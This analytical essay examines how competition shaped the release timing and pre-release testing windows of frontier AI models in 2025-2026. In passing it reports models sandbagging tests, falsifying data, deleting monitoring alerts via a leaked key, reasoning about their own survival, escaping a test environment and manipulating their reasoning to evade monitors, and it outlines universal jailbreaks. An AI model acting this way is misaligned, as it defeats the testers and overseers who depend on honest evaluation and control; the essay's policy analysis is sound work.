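Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. It soon overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people put the same question to two models and choose the better answer. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT use had levelled off since the summer. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and investors were bound to notice if Google had the better model.

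On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, as Google had done after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to put off other projects, including advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

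Four days later The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the planned launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. The Verge's anonymous sources blamed pressure from competitors and said the model was ready, according to the text reproduced by Awesome Capital (2025). OpenAI launched it on December 11, which was 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5, according to the dates in 9to5Mac.

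### Did Google set the date?

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date. "We don't turn around these models in just a week," she told reporters, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI's executives also said it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 at all.

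Simo's statement about the memo is compatible with The Verge's report. In the memo, Altman promised a model for the next week, so OpenAI had probably chosen the new date before he sent it, perhaps in the 13 days after Gemini 3 came out. So Google could have caused the change even though the code red didn't. The broader denial is less convincing, because months of work on the model don't explain why it launched on December 11 and not a week or two later.

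A leak may support Simo's claim that the model was well advanced. The Information reported that in the week before the memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told colleagues that a model code-named Garlic was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kahn identifies Garlic as GPT-5.2, but The Information seems to have thought that Garlic would come later, so the leak may concern another model.

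The Verge's sources were anonymous, so they count as the second grade of evidence, but they predicted the release date to within two days. On that evidence, GPT-5.2 was a defensive release. It wasn't a spoiler, because OpenAI offered it first to paying customers and had good reason to sell it regardless of the effect on Google.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives overruled employees who had asked for a later launch so that the company could improve the model. The Journal didn't say that these employees were worried about safety, and they may have wanted a faster or more accurate model. This makes the report weaker evidence of a safety problem than the complaints from OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o and o3. If The Verge was right about the original plan, moving the launch forward also took less than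 three weeks from the staff's schedule.

OpenAI may not have needed to hurry. Gemini 3 affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). He couldn't have known this in early December, but companies that respond to every strong launch by a rival will sometimes rush unnecessarily.

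### GPT-5.2's tests

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, describes a wide range of tests but gives no dates or durations. OpenAI said it ran its cybersecurity and self-improvement tests on final checkpoints, which addresses one of the complaints from o3's testers, who had objected to working on earlier versions. GPT-5.2 didn't reach the company's High threshold in cybersecurity or self-improvement. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, as it had its predecessors, and kept the same safeguards.

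Two outside groups tested the model. In tests by the security company Irregular, its average success rate over repeated attempts was 100% on simulated network attacks, 83% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 73% on avoiding detection. Apollo Research ran what OpenAI called a full evaluation for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, though it sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task when given a goal that rewarded this.

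OpenAI had also tried GPT-5.2 on real users before the launch. In a large sample of those conversations, an automated monitor judged the model deceptive 1.6% of the time, much less than GPT-5.1. Lying about using a tool, for instance, counted as deception. Few companies could collect so much evidence so quickly, and it shows that having a popular product can partly make up for a short testing window.

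The tests found problems that OpenAI left for later. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, did worse than its predecessor in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden answers, partly because of automatic grading errors and partly because it had become worse at refusing some requests for help with illegal activities. OpenAI said it would investigate this "for future updates". Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, so the company added safeguards around the model for adult users while it was introducing a system to estimate users' ages.

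Neither problem was catastrophic, and OpenAI could change a hosted model after launch. But these examples show that an early launch can also reduce safety by leaving the people who train the model too little time to fix the faults that testers find. Two more weeks might have helped, although OpenAI might still have launched with the same faults.

On April 24, 2026, 134 days after GPT-5.2 launched, OpenAI added a section to the system card about whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5. OpenAI also found what appeared to be genuine cases of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) that the monitor could not catch from the reasoning. Delaying the launch by two weeks would have done little to get these results out before release, because OpenAI took more than four months to publish them and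 at least one of the methods it used came from a 2026 paper.

### Training for popularity

The code red may have affected how OpenAI trained later models more than how long it tested GPT-5.2. In his memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example goal. User signals include which answer people choose when ChatGPT shows them two. According to the Journal, OpenAI had relied heavily on these choices to train GPT-4o, using a method called "local user preference optimization".

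The method worked very well commercially. Early versions of GPT-4o trained this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people on LM Arena loved them, and daily use of ChatGPT rose. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make a model unsafe, and the method later helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Platformer reported that people used ChatGPT less when OpenAI reduced the flattery.

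OpenAI said it had since changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in tests involving self-harm, mental health and emotional dependence, so there is no sign that the memo made this model more sycophantic. By the launch, the memo was ten days old and customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so any effects would be more likely to show up in later models. Training a model to please people can make testers' jobs harder even when they have plenty of time, because a flattering answer often looks like a good one in a short test.

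### Fifteen minutes on February 5

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and doing other long tasks on a computer. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic went 15 minutes early. OODA Loop reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* that the companies were competing for business customers and criticising each other in public, and that both were due to show advertisements during the Super Bowl that Sunday.

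Publishing 15 minutes before a rival can bring valuable publicity. The company that publishes first can claim the best score on a coding test until the other publishes a higher one, and a journalist with a story ready about one model may not rewrite it to give the other equal space. The 15 minutes are negligible for testing, since they are only about 1% of three eight-hour days and the company has already decided to release the model by then.

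The choice of day could affect testing much more than the choice of hour. If Anthropic changed the time because of OpenAI, that is good evidence that it wanted attention, but not that either company chose February 5 because of the other. The shared hour is also weak evidence of that, since Californian companies often announce products at 10 a.m. Both models also had obvious paying customers. The launches were at most defensive, and neither looks like a spoiler.

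According to OODA Loop, Altman suggested a different reason for the quick release, saying that using GPT-5.3-Codex in its own development had helped OpenAI release it much sooner. If AI speeds up development, a company can launch sooner without dropping any tests, but outside evaluators don't automatically work faster too. A two-week evaluation that used to fit easily between two models may come to look like a long delay, particularly if a rival is about to launch.

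### Three working days with Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran a broad set of its own tests on Opus 4.6, covering its safeguards, honesty, ability to sabotage work, awareness of being tested, and dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators had much less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with AI and spot-checked by hand, lists three working days for the UK AI Security Institute and a one-week window for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute had been given eight days with Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier.

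The institute had earlier estimated that three days is roughly enough to run automated tests but leaves little time to check the results or write them up. It isn't enough for thorough red teaming or an uplift study.

Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. It probably needed new experiments because Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. As with Muse Spark, this makes good results in standard tests less reassuring, and evaluators have to design tests the model won't recognise.

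Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was useful, because a hurried report saying that it had found nothing alarming might have reassured people more than the evidence justified. But the decision didn't delay the launch. Anthropic went ahead ten days after providing the second checkpoint, with its own tests and the governments' short ones.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
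| UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | Early access, length not published |
| CAISI | One-week window | Early access, length not published |
| Apollo Research | No formal assessment | Assessment of a near-final version |

Apollo did assess GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the same day. OpenAI may have given Apollo more time, or the model may have been easier to assess with existing tests. OpenAI didn't publish how long Apollo had access, so the assessment isn't evidence that OpenAI was more willing to wait for testing.

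An evaluation of 20 business days, the European code's example, would have ended around February 23 if counted from Apollo's second checkpoint. Anthropic would have launched about two and a half weeks later than it did, leaving OpenAI with the only new model in the week of the Super Bowl. The commercial cost would have been real but modest for a company that expected to sell the model for months. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had planned a longer evaluation and cut it because of OpenAI. It may have intended all along to give outsiders only a few days.

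### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the company's safety framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

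OpenAI based the decision on three kinds of test, covering professional hacking competitions, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold on all three. It improved most clearly on the simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It still failed some of the hardest scenarios, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate set from Irregular that required planning an attack in several stages.

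In one scenario the model set off too many alarms, so the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. When OpenAI fixed the mistake and ran the test again, the model tried similar tricks and failed. Testers with no time for a second run would have had to report a success that depended partly on their own mistake.

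OpenAI had begun testing the new safeguards before the model was ready. From December 2025, red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking a monitoring system attached to earlier models. They found six complete universal jailbreaks (methods that get past the safeguards on every request in a test set) and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK institute then developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 tries at each of a set of harmful requests, it succeeded on about 78% of them.

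Ten hours would fit into the three working days the same institute had with Opus 4.6. Short tests can therefore be very good for proving that a safeguard has a flaw, but they are much worse for proving that a safeguard works or that a model won't misbehave, because that requires testers to keep looking and find nothing.

OpenAI's red teamers found these jailbreaks before launch, but the company judged that they were not serious enough to block the release and said it would fix them. It was relying on other protections, including investigating and banning suspicious accounts and requiring frequent users of the riskiest abilities to prove their identity. This is a reasonable way to run a hosted service, provided the company notices attacks before they do much damage. A longer testing window might not have changed the outcome, because more testing would probably have revealed more jailbreaks,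 and OpenAI had already decided that it could launch with some.

### The SB 53 dispute

The High rating led to a legal dispute. Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

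OpenAI had put safeguards in place against people misusing GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required any model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these.

OpenAI replied that such safeguards are necessary only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest the stricter rule, and promised to clarify the wording in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

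If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI's own account makes its position harder to defend. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but reviewed that use only after it happened. It admitted that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguard for internal use must.

OpenAI's reading also creates a problem for the company, because it had no reliable test for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a test of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that this couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, yet it concluded that the model didn't have enough autonomy to matter, even though it couldn't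 measure autonomy well.

Apollo's results make the missing safeguards more relevant. When instructed to sabotage another model's training, GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed human experts. Its average score, counting the best of ten attempts, was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It rarely deceived anyone without being told to, but it sometimes deliberately did badly in tests of biology or chemistry knowledge, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it.

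Competition with Anthropic is only a possible explanation for any breach. The wording OpenAI called ambiguous concerned the use of models inside the company, and its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex before the public launch. Delaying that launch would therefore not by itself have satisfied the stricter rule. OpenAI would have had to restrict its own use of the model or finish the safeguards, and it said it was speeding up work on them.

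OpenAI could also have clarified the framework before launching. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Changing one sentence needn't have taken long. OpenAI said it had realised only recently that the wording was unclear, so a slower launch might have given it time to fix the wording first.

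The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, but that alone wouldn't be much of a deterrent. ChatGPT was expected to bring in nearly $10 billion in 2025, so a $5 million fine would equal less than five hours of its revenue.

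## Restricted and delayed releases in 2026

Two months after launching Opus 4.6 a few minutes before OpenAI's model, Anthropic had a much stronger model and decided not to sell it to the public. When a developer holds back a model, its rivals can hold back too, or release something similar and win the customers it is turning away. OpenAI did some of each until the US government held it back as well.

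| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| April 14 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| May 7 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| June 9 | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Export controls lead Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
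| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| Early September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Google, which develops competing models, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor. More than 40 other organisations got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before models like this became common.

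By restricting the model, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme. It also promised partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Altman called the restriction fear-based marketing, according to AIChief. The danger was real, although exclusive access is also good publicity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company was adding about 150 organisations. An unauthorised group reportedly got into the model despite the restriction.

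### What OpenAI copied

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Willison (2026) read this as a response to Mythos. The timing supports this, but the release was part of a programme OpenAI had started in February, which checks users' identities before loosening a model's safeguards. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) said the programme would be extended to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's short list.

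OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to everyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts each are far too few to tell the models apart. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI took 16 days. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so Anthropic's model may still have been somewhat better.

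OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure two weeks after GPT-5.5. It was hardly more capable than the public model. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company had mainly trained it to be more permissive. In OpenAI's example, the public GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw, the version for verified defenders wrote one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote one and ran it against a live test server.

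Anthropic had withheld a model, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only the use of some of its abilities. OpenAI relied solely on refusals and filters to stop malicious users from using the model's hacking skills. The British institute had needed about ten hours to get past similar protections on GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI copied Anthropic by restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive version, and benefited from Anthropic's restraint when it released GPT-5.5 to the public. GPT-5.5 wasn't a spoiler, although Help Net Security described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos in *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in 16 days and would have had plenty of customers for it anyway. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the release date, though no documents or testimony show that it did.

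Anthropic's approach soon came to resemble OpenAI's. In June it announced Fable 5 for the public and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic may have arrived at this approach independently, since it had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

### Anthropic's models disappear

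On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The dispute was partly about a technique for getting Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. According to Techopedia, Anthropic said the same behaviour was possible with GPT-5.5 and other models. Anthropic retrained a filter, government testers confirmed that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of attempts, and Fable 5 came back after 19 days.

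OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, while Anthropic's models were unavailable. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI also said it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in seven countries and the EU. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) asked why the government had allowed this model but stopped Anthropic's, and pointed to reports of personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration. OpenAI probably gained from Anthropic's absence, but it had been expanding the programme for months, and there is no sign that it timed the update to take advantage.

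### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The same week, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn against a public release without approval.

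OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. It complained publicly that the process kept its best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the norm. The administration was still working out how to test new models under an executive order, with an August deadline.

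The public release came 13 days after the preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and he called the government's technical abilities impressive. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards before the preview. Altman didn't list the changes, so it is impossible to say whether they made the model much safer or mostly satisfied officials.

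The request probably delayed the launch by at most thirteen days, assuming OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. If it would have staggered the release anyway, the delay was shorter.

OpenAI hasn't published how much money it lost from the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6. It kept selling GPT-5.5 during the delay, so it lost only the additional sales that the new model would have brought. In 2025, ChatGPT was expected to bring in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year, or about $356 million every 13 days. If GPT-5.6 would have raised that by 5%, the delay cost about $18 million. The 5% is a guess, and OpenAI's revenue in 2026 may well have been higher, but the loss would have to be many times larger to seriously hurt the company.

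The timing may have mattered more. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on June 26, customers would have had five days with it before Fable 5 returned. Instead, reviewers compared the two from the first day, and many preferred Fable 5 for the hardest work.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as GPT-5.6, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, updated its model that week. Both companies' models were cheaper than OpenAI's but weaker. Neither company seems to have been exploiting the delay, because it would then have launched during the 13 days when most of OpenAI's customers were waiting, not in the week when the wait ended.

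The government had restrained both leading American developers within two weeks, so neither gained a lasting advantage over the other. A company that restrains itself can lose ground to rivals that don't, which may be why safety researchers and company leaders who favour slowing down often want rules that apply to everyone.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. It was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's framework defines Critical roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model can do damage during training and testing.

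A group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response, and it tightened internal security further when early results suggested how capable Astra was, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Kahn doesn't say how long the pause lasted, so its cost is even harder to estimate than that of the GPT-5.6 delay.

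Unlike the earlier delays, the pause slowed the building of models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview during the months when the public could not, and OpenAI's staff could presumably use GPT-5.6 while it waited for approval. A delayed release therefore sets a developer back less than it seems to. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human work, by the company's own measure. A developer that stops training also gives up some of that advantage.

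OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he also thought the strongest argument for quickly training smarter models was the need to build defences. Kahn called this circular because it makes more powerful models the answer to dangerous ones. The argument makes more sense if defenders get the new models before attackers do, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing.

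### How long should defenders have?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the best head start for defenders using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The developer moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. While defenders have the new model to themselves, attackers have to use the previous one.

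A defender and an attacker then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install only gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it). Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by working backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average.

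Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview gives an attacker a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. With its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the figures are 22% and 14%. Defenders also do better with Mythos Preview, but their improvement is smaller. The average times for a single flaw are derived from these estimates and exclude exploits that attackers derive from a patch.

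| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, even though the defender works faster than before. Giving it only to defenders puts the defender ahead by about a week and a half. Defenders still suffer some damage after shipping a patch, because the patch takes about nine weeks to reach every user.

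The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. It improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. The penalty for the delay is 1.2 units, so the developer's payoff rises by 2.28 units.

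The number of days depends heavily on the assumptions. The best window is only 12 weeks with one flaw, whereas Glasswing's partners had thousands to deal with. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves because there are no public data on it. They asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the weekly probabilities from benchmark results. When they varied the estimates 150 times, giving defenders early access was still the best choice for Mythos Preview 95% of the time. This supports the general strategy, provided the AI panel's estimates weren't systematically biased.

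Some of the simplifications matter less. The attacker in the model cares only about doing damage and ignores expense, which exaggerates the harm. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has progressed, which no real defender can do.

The game's most serious omission is competition. A 168-day window starting on April 7 would have lasted until September 22, but GPT-5.5 came out in April. If attackers could have easily bypassed its safeguards, defenders would have had only 16 days, plus the few weeks some partners had used Mythos Preview before the announcement. The defender in the game needs about ten weeks on average to ship one patch. GPT-5.5's safeguards presumably preserved part of the head start, but the game doesn't include safeguards either.

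A developer also has less reason to wait when a rival is about to catch up. Delay loses it more business, because customers can go elsewhere, and protects fewer people, because attackers can soon use the rival's model. In the game, the best window gets shorter as the developer loses more from delay. A developer that wanted the full 24 weeks would therefore need its rivals to wait as well, or a government to make them.

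Even a shortened window can be useful. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that well-meant delays may make AI more dangerous. It focuses more on a model that could take over from humans, or help a few people seize power, than on hackers. Such a model would probably come from an earlier one that a company was already using to automate its research, and the earlier model would shape its successor's goals. By the time anyone tested the successor for public release, it might be able to fake good behaviour, and competition would push the company to release it. Safety measures would therefore have to be in place when the company first used the earlier model for research.

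Delaying a release does nothing about that earlier stage, and it widens the gap between the models inside companies and those everyone else can study. Governments and the public then know less about what is coming, outside researchers can't use the best models for safety work, and a few companies hold more of the power. The post's author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did, misses most of the benefits of a public release, and would have released Mythos soon after Anthropic trained it. The author recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

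The author concedes that delaying a release probably reduces the risk of misuse over the following weeks or months, and that it could be a first step towards slowing development. A public release lets competitors use the model for their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The author considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing early, and describes the overall view as tentative.

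The disagreement with *The Oracle's Gambit* is mostly about where the danger comes from. Keeping a model from the public while defenders repair their software makes sense if the main danger is criminals using it, but it restricts the wrong users if the main danger is the model itself and the company still lets it do research. For Mythos Preview, the first concern seems stronger, because the model's ability to find flaws was well documented and the post itself puts the risk of a global catastrophe from such models quite low. The second concern becomes more important as companies hand more of their research to AI.

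The cases also differ in how much they widened the gap. Thirteen days made little difference to what the public knew about GPT-5.6, but Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for 105 days when the company announced Fable 5. OpenAI's training pause came closest to what the post recommends because it slowed development.

Material OpenAI published in September gives some support to the post's worry about models used inside companies. The company admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI models build their successors with little human help. Pachocki wrote that developers were losing one of their main ways of checking for misbehaviour, reading a model's written reasoning. According to Kahn, models such as Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and some can finish complex tasks without writing any.

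Pachocki expected progress to depend increasingly on how far companies could trust this monitoring. He also wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, so enforcing it would cover a stage that delaying a release does not affect.

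## Testing time compared across releases

The outside auditors Pachocki wanted would need time with each model before its release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers and evaluators have published enough dates since 2023 to compare that figure with the time evaluators got.

### Six working days

Most of the testing windows below come from miclchen's compilation. Original documents confirm two of them. OpenAI (2025) wrote in GPT-4.5's system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for 7 days, and METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The weekday counts ignore public holidays.

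| Release | Launch | Outside tester | Window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Not stated; recruiting began in August 2022 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
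| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week at most | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 |
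| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 (preview) | METR | Not stated | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release | |

The median of the eleven known lengths is six weekdays, less than a third of the European figure. Only GPT-5 comes close to the European figure. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the launch, but it shared preliminary results on August 1 and put the length of its evaluation at three weeks. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said the extra access had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

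Twenty days may be more than some models need. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that miclchen quotes, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". GPT-4.5 probably wasn't one, because OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" and it did worse than o1 on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The six days for o1-preview are harder to defend, because it was the first reasoning model OpenAI released. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their abilities.

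Testing time has risen and fallen across releases. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from about five weekdays to six and then three. In September 2026 it got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although OpenAI had just let it test GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Anthropic had given the institute Mythos Preview in April, so this may be a single decision rather than a policy. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute can still find problems after launch but can no longer help Anthropic fix its safeguards beforehand.

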